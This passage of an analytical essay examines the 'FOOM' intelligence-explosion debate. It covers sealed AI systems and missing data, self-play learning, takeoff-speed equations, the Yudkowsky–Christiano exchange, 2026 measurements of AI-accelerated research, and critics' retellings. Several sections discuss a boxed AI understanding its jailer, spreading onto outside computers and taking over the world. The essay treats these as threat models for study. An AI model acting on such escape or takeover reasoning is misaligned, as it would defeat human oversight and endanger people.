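François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning software Keras, made a broader objection in 2017. His essay, whose opening appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, starts from Good's 1965 paragraph. Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and their culture. His examples were children who grow up in the wild, who never acquire language, and a gifted person born ten thousand years ago, who could do little with the gift. He thought surroundings limited human intelligence more than the brain did, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He accused believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a "brain in jar" that could become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation.

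Yudkowsky replied a few days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that he knew of no major technical writer in the field, including himself and Bostrom, who claimed that problem-solving could go on independently of the environment. This is his clearest rejection of the view the 2008 commenter attributed to him, but it came nine years later, so it is better evidence of his views in 2017 than in 2008.

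He agreed with Chollet that a mind needs some experience, and illustrated this with a biased coin. Suppose you start with no idea how often the coin comes up heads. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to the eighteenth-century mathematicians Bayes and Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

This gives 1/2 before the first toss and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin's true chance of heads is 73 percent, a dozen tosses will probably bring the estimate near three-quarters, and a couple of hundred will bring it close to 73 percent.

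The example supports both sides. A general rule can adapt to any coin after surprisingly few tosses, which was Yudkowsky's point. He complained that Chollet had gone from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down" without an argument. But with no tosses, the estimate stays at 1/2, and a faster computer only reaches the same estimate sooner.

In Yudkowsky's other examples, the AI is also connected to the world. He asked why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet" or the stock market, and he expected it to learn from online papers and databases. His reply is a strong argument that an AI with access to these things could learn rapidly. Chollet's essay shows at most that a mind needs a suitable environment, and the internet may be one.

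### Forty bits in a trillion steps

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, gave the missing-data argument a mathematical form. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked SL4 subscribers for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside information on how to do it. By September he had written a small self-improving program and a draft paper. In an email quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he explained that self-improvement, as he meant it, uses only information available at the start, which excludes machine learning, education, evolution and economic growth.

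Mahoney made isolation part of the definition of recursive self-improvement. By his standard, an AI that gets better by reading the internet is learning rather than recursively self-improving.

His result concerns algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same measure to oracles. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros contains very little algorithmic information, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses usually contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

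Mahoney considers a series of programs *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, in which each writes the next and each is better at reaching a fixed goal. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reports Mahoney's proof that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*. The reason is simple. If you have the first program, you can recreate the *n*th by letting the series run and counting to *n*. You need only *P*₁, a short instruction to keep going, and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. So

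K(*P*ₙ) ≤ K(*P*₁) + log₂ *n* + a small constant,

where K stands for algorithmic information and the formula leaves out a few bits that mark where the number ends. After 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, the AI has gained about 40 bits at most. That is enough to store five letters of plain text. At one rewrite per second, it would take almost 35,000 years.

Yampolskiy concluded that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But a program can gain algorithmic information without gaining anything useful. Peter de Blanc had given an example on SL4, quoted by McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*. A machine builds copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. There are infinitely many different copies but only finitely many short programs, so some copies must contain more algorithmic information than the original, even though none of them is any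 cleverer.

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (November 2008), Yudkowsky imagined a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner. The winner may be intricate, but it contains no more algorithmic information than the rules of the contest, because the rules are enough to recreate it. He added that an AI that took in many random bits would gain much algorithmic information but learn nothing. The LessWrong discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* makes the same point against a later version of the argument, which assumed that a program with a better model of the world must be more complex.

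Yampolskiy also offered a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then can. Because the rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes whatever a program could solve after any amount of rewriting. By that definition, a newborn baby can already do calculus. In 2008, Yudkowsky had mocked this kind of reasoning as the theory that Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist.

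Mahoney's bound does set an important limit on a sealed AI, which cannot work out facts that nothing in the box determines, however long it thinks. One example is a particular person's ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits. Others are the layout of a foreign city and the side effects of an untested drug. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he wrote that looking at the stars tells you where you are in the universe but doesn't help much with learning new mathematics.

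In the same post he came closest to saying that a sealed mind could keep growing. He wrote that the theorems about closed systems would let such a mind reach the mathematical level of an unimaginably large civilisation, but that it "might perhaps be more limited" in practice if it ran on a laptop. This claim covered only mathematics and assumed unlimited memory. One reader found the argument he was attacking "obviously silly" because nobody would claim that self-improvement has to happen without sensory input, though Mahoney had asked for self-improvement of that kind a few months earlier.

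### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level without training on any human games. It began with the rules and improved by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses these estimates to explore many possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays complete games this way, and the rules determine who has won. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winners, so the next search starts from better estimates.

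DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games it learned from. AlphaZero therefore did very well without outside data, but it needed a great deal of computing power.

In principle, anyone with the training program, the rules and the random numbers could recreate AlphaZero's network exactly. If a short seed generates the random numbers, the finished network contains hardly any more algorithmic information than the program that began the training. Training gives the network quick access to the consequences of the rules. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this gain because it doesn't count running time, so a program that wins immediately can have the same complexity as one that would need longer than the age of the universe.

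In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which had recently taught itself superhuman Go in three days. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" (artificial general intelligence) couldn't surpass people's grasp of how to reason and do science in much the same way. He added that human civilisation had also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it had no aliens to learn from.

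But civilisation could test its ideas against the world. When a bridge fell down or a crop failed, people learned that they were wrong. A sealed computer can contain a perfect copy of Go because the rules are all that matters in the game, but nobody has a set of rules for a human cell that a computer can run both exactly and quickly. There can also be a limit to what a program can learn from a game. As Yampolskiy pointed out, researchers have solved checkers, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot improve.

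### What a closed system needs

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to say when this kind of learning could go beyond games. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, describes a system with no inputs or outputs. An agent learns inside it, and an observer outside judges the agent's performance but cannot pass anything back. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired ability if it has three things:

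- feedback, meaning that something inside the system scores its attempts, and the scores keep agreeing with what the observer wants
- coverage, meaning that it keeps producing varied enough experience and doesn't narrow down to a few habits
- scale, meaning enough memory and computing power

His example is a machine that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The system contains a collection of theorems and conjectures and a program that checks formal proofs, such as Lean. The agent earns one point for each new proof that passes. It can also invent lemmas, or intermediate results, and store them for later. Over time it learns which lemmas are useful and proves harder theorems, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

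The leading AI models learn from a huge amount of human mathematics before they try anything of this kind, so if one of them proved the hypothesis, that would not show that Schaul's closed system could have done so.

Schaul himself says that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. In other fields, the lack of new data limits the feedback the agent can get. To learn which drugs work, for example, it would need a scorer inside the box that already contained the answer or could derive it from data there. The promise of "any desired ability" is therefore much less sweeping than it sounds.

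He asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates, who talk undisturbed for thousands of years without observing anything, and to consider what wisdom they would have produced. *Think Twice* happens to contain a discouraging precedent. The theory that everything consists of a few classical elements lasted for thousands of years, until people had a scientific method for testing such ideas.

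Schaul thought no existing way of training language models would be enough. How well a model predicts the next word is a poor guide to whether its answers are useful. Human ratings are a better guide, but they come from outside the system. A program that imitates human ratings can run inside it, but the agent may learn to exploit the program's mistakes. Schaul suggested having the agent play many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable scoring rule, while a separate judge decides which games are worth playing.

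He was discussing what is possible in the long run and explicitly set aside whether it was practical. He also wrote that people who build a superintelligence will almost surely want to keep checking on it, which means opening the system.

### Language models that teach themselves

The simplest way for a language model to learn without new data would be to train on its own writing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains why this doesn't improve the model. If a model writes "heads" 70 percent of the time, a successor that learns perfectly from its text will also write "heads" 70 percent of the time.

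Things get worse with a limited sample, because rare words and ideas gradually disappear. Suppose one word in a thousand is "axolotl", and the next model trains on a thousand words. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample doesn't include the word, and then the new model can never learn it.

Adding a judge helps only if the judge brings in a standard of its own. If the same text has shaped both the writer and the judge, their agreement is not independent evidence that an answer is true. Measurements of the world can provide that evidence, so, according to the paper, even a very autonomous system might still constantly seek outside data.

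*Absolute Zero* (2025) gets its independent standard from a computer that runs code. A language model invents programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and people write none of the puzzles or answers. The model must predict what a program will output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Before a puzzle is added to the collection, the computer runs it to check that it works, is safe and gives the same result each time. The computer also runs code to check the model's solutions.

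The method raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. Unlike AlphaZero, the models had already learned from trillions of words and fragments of words, many of them from code that people had written. The larger models also gained more, which suggests that self-play was drawing on abilities they already had.

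R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues described later in 2025, did not use the computer to check answers. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems, another copy answered each problem several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. One small model's mathematics scores rose by about 6.5 points. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. The model could improve for a while using its own answers as feedback, but that feedback was becoming less accurate, which is the danger Schaul had described.

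### What the box can check

How far a sealed AI could get therefore depends on the subject, and mainly on whether the AI can detect its own mistakes without outside data.

| Subject | Check available inside the box | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | the rules | nothing |
| Mathematics | a proof checker | nothing |
| Programming | running the code | what users want, how other systems behave |
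| AI research | tests on stored data | new data, larger computers |
| Biology | results of old experiments | results of new ones |
| Politics | historical records | what people are thinking and doing now |

The second premise of the missing-data argument fails in mathematics. An AI can discover new theorems, and be sure of them, without observing anything. The same is true of much programming, as long as the task has an exact description. But an AI that was superhuman only in these areas would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

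AI research is the skill that matters most to the FOOM scenario, because the AI has to be good at it to improve itself. Suppose the builders seal the AI in with a million books. It can train each new design on half of them and test how well the design predicts the other half, as the students in *That Alien Message* tested their theories on rows they hadn't seen. Better designs would learn more from the same books, until there was little left to learn. The AI would then know few new facts about the world, but it might learn extremely fast once somebody opened the box.

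Yudkowsky considered something close to this in his reply to Chollet. He imagined AI researchers running a thousand times faster in a virtual environment, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and suggested that AI progress might then be 50 times as fast. The figure was only an illustration, and his researchers would start with everything today's scientists know. Even so, this is the strongest argument for a takeoff without new data, because much of AI research consists of running programs. How far a sealed machine could get this way depends on how much progress needs bigger computers, which it could not obtain.

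In biology, the AI could still do useful work with the library. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One described how fish oil affects the blood, and the other described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson suggested, without doing any experiments, that fish oil might help these patients, and it took a clinical trial a few years later to show that it did help some of them. A sealed AI might find thousands of such connections in a day, but without a laboratory it could not tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

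Politics is harder still, because the facts keep changing. A sealed AI could learn from its books how people bargain, lie and form alliances, which partly answers Hales's doubt about whether a bottled AI could understand its jailer. But it could not learn who had resigned since the builders closed the box, and it would have to ask the gatekeeper for polls to predict next month's election.

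## Why the rise was expected to take weeks or hours

Proponents of FOOM gave few figures for how long the rise would take. The clearest forecast is in Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement", which *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* dates to 1 December 2008. He thought a fast, local jump in capability was likely, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He didn't say what year to expect it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long written exchange on the same question, contains two more figures.

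| Who and when | Time | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "a month or two (or a day or two)" | speculation |
| Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008 | weeks or hours | forecast |
| Yudkowsky, the next day | five minutes to spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware | illustration |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | a month, or possibly an hour, between mediocre and great self-improvement | forecast |
| Christiano, 2021 | about a year from the point where AI matches human output | forecast |
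| Byrnes, 2025 | up to two years, possibly a week | forecast |

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky also wrote that he expected the world economy to grow at 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds describe how the end would look to its victims, but not how long the AI would have taken to become capable of causing it.

### Feeding the output back in

Yudkowsky based his 2008 forecast on a change in what drives progress. Scientists improve their tools and theories, but their brains stay much the same. He therefore treated past progress as the output of a roughly constant source, following some curve *y* = *f*(*t*). An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking becomes a better improver each time, so its rate of progress depends on how good it already is. *Sustained Strong Recursion* writes this as

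d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

You can test whether a process has this form by changing *y* and seeing how the rate responds. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018, and seeing how much chip progress slows or speeds up. He said he couldn't give the answer because he didn't work at Intel.

He argued from history that evolution had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that those brains, once they stopped changing much, had produced exponential growth in technology. If that technology were now used to improve the brain itself, he expected progress either to stop quickly or to run away. A pace that people could follow would require exactly the right amount of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely.

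How fast the runaway is depends on *f*. Suppose that d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*, that *y* starts at 1, and that time is in years. The time to reach a level *Y* is then

*t* = (*Y*^(1−*p*) − 1) / (1 − *p*),

or ln *Y* if *p* is exactly 1. Whatever the value of *p*, the AI starts out improving at a rate of 100 percent a year.

| *p* | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Whole rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
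| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 13.7 years | 43.2 years | about 61 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 329 days | 33 days | 3.3 days | just under 1 year |

With *p* at 2, the next tenfold rise takes about eight hours, and the equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. The short times come only at the end, as in the doubling series of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. Here the AI needs six months to double its ability the first time.

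Nobody knew the value of *p*, and it might not be extreme. At 0.9 the thousandfold rise takes about ten years, and at 1.1 about five. According to a reply in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, it was an open question which AIs would gain the extra power in the growth equation. One reason to expect a low value, given by Goetz, was that continued work on a single problem, such as making faster chips, tends to need exponentially more resources for the same progress.

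The value also depends on how you measure ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Yudkowsky's evidence for a high value again came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the step to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. This suggests that returns to better brain design had not fallen sharply by the time humans evolved, but it is weak evidence about returns beyond that point.

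Yudkowsky didn't trust such equations to predict the course of a takeoff either. He wrote that real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and insights, and that feedback would amplify even small irregularities, so he would make only qualitative predictions. Goetz asked how he could then say that the rise might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky compared the problem to predicting the path of an asteroid. Someone who can't predict its exact path can still say that it probably won't pass through one small gap. He thought the speeds at which people could keep up were a similarly narrow range.

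That answer assumes that the AI's speed could be almost anything. Goetz replied that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for many years, and that it would then temporarily depend on the human economy for parts. It would therefore start at a human pace, and the question would be how quickly it could exceed that pace.

Yudkowsky thought the AI could leave quickly, because chips are much faster than neurons and it could spread onto outside computers. He expected the real FOOM to begin once the AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it. Goetz thought that if FOOM began only at such an advanced stage, people might have years or decades of warning.

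### Fermi's pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

In a reactor, each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. After 10,000 rounds, a *k* of 0.9994 leaves about 0.25% of the starting number of neutrons, while a *k* of 1.0006 produces about 400 times the starting number. A difference of about 0.12% in *k* therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

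Fermi's reactor ran at a multiplication factor (*k*) of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

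The comparison is good support for the idea of a threshold, but not for any particular speed. *k* determines whether the reaction grows, while the speed depends on both *k* and how long each round takes. If an AI needed a month for each round of self-improvement, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. Yudkowsky said he didn't mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, only as a simple process to start from.

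He then described three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so fast that reinvesting is useless. If the gain is only the natural logarithm of the work, a million units of work gain about 14 units, and putting those 14 back in adds almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI raises the growth rate of the whole economy step by step, and no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year.
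- In an "intelligence explosion", one AI gets large returns within a short time because it can rewrite its software or get more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky still defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he called the size of the returns an open problem. He proposed that each side write down the curve it assumed so people could check it against history. His position was more modest than in 2008, when he argued that history nearly ruled out a gradual takeoff.

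### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano argued against a sudden jump. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. He also argued that a gradual takeoff would change the world sooner than a sudden one would, because weaker AI systems would already matter a great deal.

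His main reason was that before anyone has an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. He also argued that if it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on one that would merely transform the world. Somebody would have done so and made a large profit. He rejected the comparison with chimpanzees because evolution did not select them for the kind of usefulness humans have. AI developers aim for usefulness all along, so he expected it to rise more steadily.

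Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section in 2021. He agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come before a good one, but thought the gap might be only a month or an hour, just as Fermi's reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no currency with 95 percent of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thought that regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from doubling world output before the world ended, however useful it became.

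In the conversation that followed, Christiano asked why an AI should overtake human researchers only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not when it could do so in a year. If people double AI's abilities in about a year, an AI that could do the same by itself would contribute as much as they do. As it improved further, it would become the main source of progress, so there should be a period in which it is ahead of people but not yet very fast. This is a strong argument against a direct jump from doubling in a year to doubling in hours. It fails if the AI's own contribution rises from almost nothing to enormous within weeks, as Yudkowsky expected.

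Christiano also suggested that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagreed more about how much people would see beforehand than about how extreme the end would be.

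Christiano did think a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly changed their minds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the smooth progress Christiano was talking about, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

### An explosion in software alone

In 2025 Forethought published an analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of whether AI could set off an explosion by improving only its software, while its computing power stayed the same. Research of this kind avoids the problem of measuring intelligence by measuring efficiency, *A*, which is how much useful work an AI gets out of a given amount of computation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains the usual reasoning:

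1. If a company has computing power *C* and AI can do research as well as people can, the amount of AI labour is *C* × *A*.
2. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The model therefore raises the amount of labour to a power λ, which is at most 1.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A second number, β, measures how quickly.
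4. Together these make the rate of progress proportional to *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

This is the earlier growth equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β, so efficiency grows faster than exponentially if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.75 and efficiency initially improves at 100 percent a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 3.3 years when β is 0.5 (*p* = 1.25) and more than 18 years when β is 1 (*p* = 0.75).

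The AI in this model receives no extra computing power, so it meets one of the three conditions for isolation. But *C* is all the computing power a large AI company already owns. With λ at 0.75, a project with a thousandth of that computing power and equally good software would progress about 180 times more slowly, and the 3.3 years would become nearly six centuries. A small sealed project could keep up only if it started with far better software, as Byrnes expects it would.

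*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also objects that smooth equations leave out the time each improvement takes. An AI may need only seconds to redesign the program that gives a model its tools, but training a new model takes months, and a new way of making chips takes decades. An equation can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they can't get shorter than some minimum, growth settles into a fast exponential and eventually levels off. For example, if an AI became ten times better in each three-month round, a thousandfold rise would take nine months. For the same rise to take a week, each round would have to take a little over two days.

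*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* uses the computation needed for training to estimate the minimum time the rise would take. It estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and assumes that each further level takes ten times as many. At the time, the world had fewer than a million top AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. An AI that somehow controlled all of them might climb three levels in a week on the low estimate, but less than one on the high estimate. The essay concludes that a takeoff within days or hours is possible but unlikely.

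The world has more chips now, but the estimate still matters for a sealed AI with only a few. Ten such chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a sealed AI that had to retrain itself for every improvement could not become superintelligent on them within days. A seed AI that improved by editing its own code might avoid this limit, but today's AI gets most of its abilities from training.

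### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026 researchers could try something like the Intel experiment on AI research itself. Companies were giving their staff better AI every few months, and outsiders could check whether progress sped up.

One common measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined an AI's 50 percent time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the AI completes 50 percent of the time. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by then public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

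That is roughly a tenfold rise each year, so a thousandfold rise would take three years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against treating the horizon as a measure of intelligence, because it could become infinite if an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic's AI speeds up the development of its successors. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' test scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

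Anthropic removed much of the evidence for that guess from the public version. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis too, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, most of that gain did not carry through to the finished models, perhaps because they still had to wait for experiments or choose what to try next. They may also have overestimated the gain.

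OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. It also reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year on a general index of capability since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate was about 17 percent higher, a much smaller difference than the doubling METR found at Anthropic.

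In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International reported on at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if AI was doing more of the work while the remaining problems got harder.

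In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

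The measurements so far fit Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano expected coding assistants to improve gradually and to speed up coding a great deal before any takeoff. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that people alone would improve the early AI, with no benefit from recursion until it was sophisticated enough to improve itself. If METR is right, AI has already been speeding up its own development for about a year, with people still in charge of the work. If today's systems count as mediocre at self-improvement, that year is also longer than the month or hour Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 for the step from mediocre to great.

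He could answer that they don't count yet, because people still choose the direction of the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that returns over a limited period cannot reveal whether a process will eventually run away, so the data can't settle this. If Anthropic's doubling is the one Christiano had in mind, his guess of six months for the next doubling would put it at about April 2027, although he was talking about the whole field, not a single company.

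None of these figures measures how fast an AI would improve with a fixed supply of computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, when researchers were using AI agents more but also had more computing power. It adds that computing power could become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

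## How critics and later writers retold the scenario

Yudkowsky's forecast of AI self-improvement over weeks or hours reached many people second-hand, through a book, a conference talk or a newspaper interview, often from someone who wanted to refute it. Some of these retellings match what he wrote, but others describe a machine that is hard to find in his writing.

Any mismatch between critics' accounts and proponents' views has two likely explanations. Critics may have merged the box, which safety researchers proposed as a precaution, with FOOM, which was a forecast. Or proponents may have held a stronger view at first and softened it later, so an accurate account of the old view now looks like an exaggeration.

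### From weeks to minutes

Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, based his criticism on quotations. In a discussion there in about 2014 of a poll of AI experts, another reader was surprised that even 10 percent of the experts seemed to accept a rise from human-level to far superhuman AI within two years. The reader thought fast takeoff was the premise that had done most to make MIRI look like cranks. Kruel replied that two years wasn't the part that sounded crankish, and quoted Yudkowsky's December 2008 forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability" within weeks or hours.

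He also quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute from 2011 to 2015. Muehlhauser had written that a superhuman machine might be developed in a server cluster but would be "everywhere moments later" once someone plugged it into the internet. Other readers objected that the two men were making different claims. Yudkowsky was predicting how long an AI would take to become superhuman, while Muehlhauser was predicting how fast an already superhuman AI could spread.

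They thought Muehlhauser's claim was loosely worded but sound, because petty criminals already controlled networks of hijacked computers, the largest with about 30 million machines. Kruel replied that even the US National Security Agency couldn't take over the internet within moments of an order from the president, though he allowed that a superintelligence might do it within days. He describes the speed and locality of FOOM accurately, and he names and quotes the people who held these views. He leaves out recursive self-improvement and treats the rise and the spread as parts of one extreme opinion.

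The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker brought FOOM to a much larger audience in 2018 with his book *Enlightenment Now*. An extract in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, describes an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people and uses its superintelligence to improve its superintelligence. In this scenario, which Pinker calls "foom", people would be powerless to stop the AI "from the instant it is turned on". He attributes the general fear of AI to "several technology commentators" and names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among those who take it seriously. But he cites no text by anyone who expected the AI to be unstoppable from the first instant.

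Pinker's retelling correctly includes self-improvement and great speed, but he added the idea that the improvement happens in an instant. A seed AI was supposed to start well below human level at most tasks, and in 2008 Yudkowsky expected people to do all the early work of improving it. Pinker's machine is already superintelligent when it begins to improve itself, so his version leaves out the rise to superintelligence that the word FOOM describes.

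According to *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, the philosopher Émile Torres accused Pinker's chapter of attacking "a small village of straw men" on superintelligence and other subjects. Pinker replied in January 2019 on Why Evolution Is True, the blog of the biologist Jerry Coyne. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Coyne wrote that Pinker's disagreements with Torres about AI were differences of opinion, not errors by Pinker. That is fair for the question of whether people could stop such an AI. But whether anyone had predicted trouble from the first instant is a question of fact, and Pinker could have answered it with a citation. He used nearly the same sentence in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he dropped the word "foom" but still cited nobody.

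Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, described a similar scenario several times within a year. In April 2023 he and the AI researcher Andrew Ng discussed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said some signatories worried about an AI "being turned on at one point" and then wiping out humanity at short notice. He thought few people really believed this.

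That June he told reporters it was "preposterously ridiculous" to fear that scientists would turn on a superintelligent system that would take over the world within minutes. 21st Century Chronicle reported the remark without saying who held this fear, so its readers got a critic's version of the scenario and no way to check it.

By early 2024 LeCun was attributing the belief to more people. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" claim a superintelligent system will take over immediately if its makers get it slightly wrong and turn it on. In March, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he described this as the first assumption of "AI doomers" in general. Eleven months earlier, he had attributed nearly the same story to only a few signatories. He named no text on any of these occasions.

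LeCun's version gets some things right. Yudkowsky expected the decisive step to come suddenly, from a small number of missing insights, and LeCun describes people who "figure out the secret". He also describes a single AI that overpowers everyone. But he leaves out recursive self-improvement. He replies that he expects people to begin with machines about as intelligent as a cat, add safeguards as they build better ones, and use well-behaved AIs to police the rogue ones. That is a reasonable answer to someone who fears a sudden invention, but it doesn't deal with a machine of modest ability that improves itself faster than people can add safeguards.

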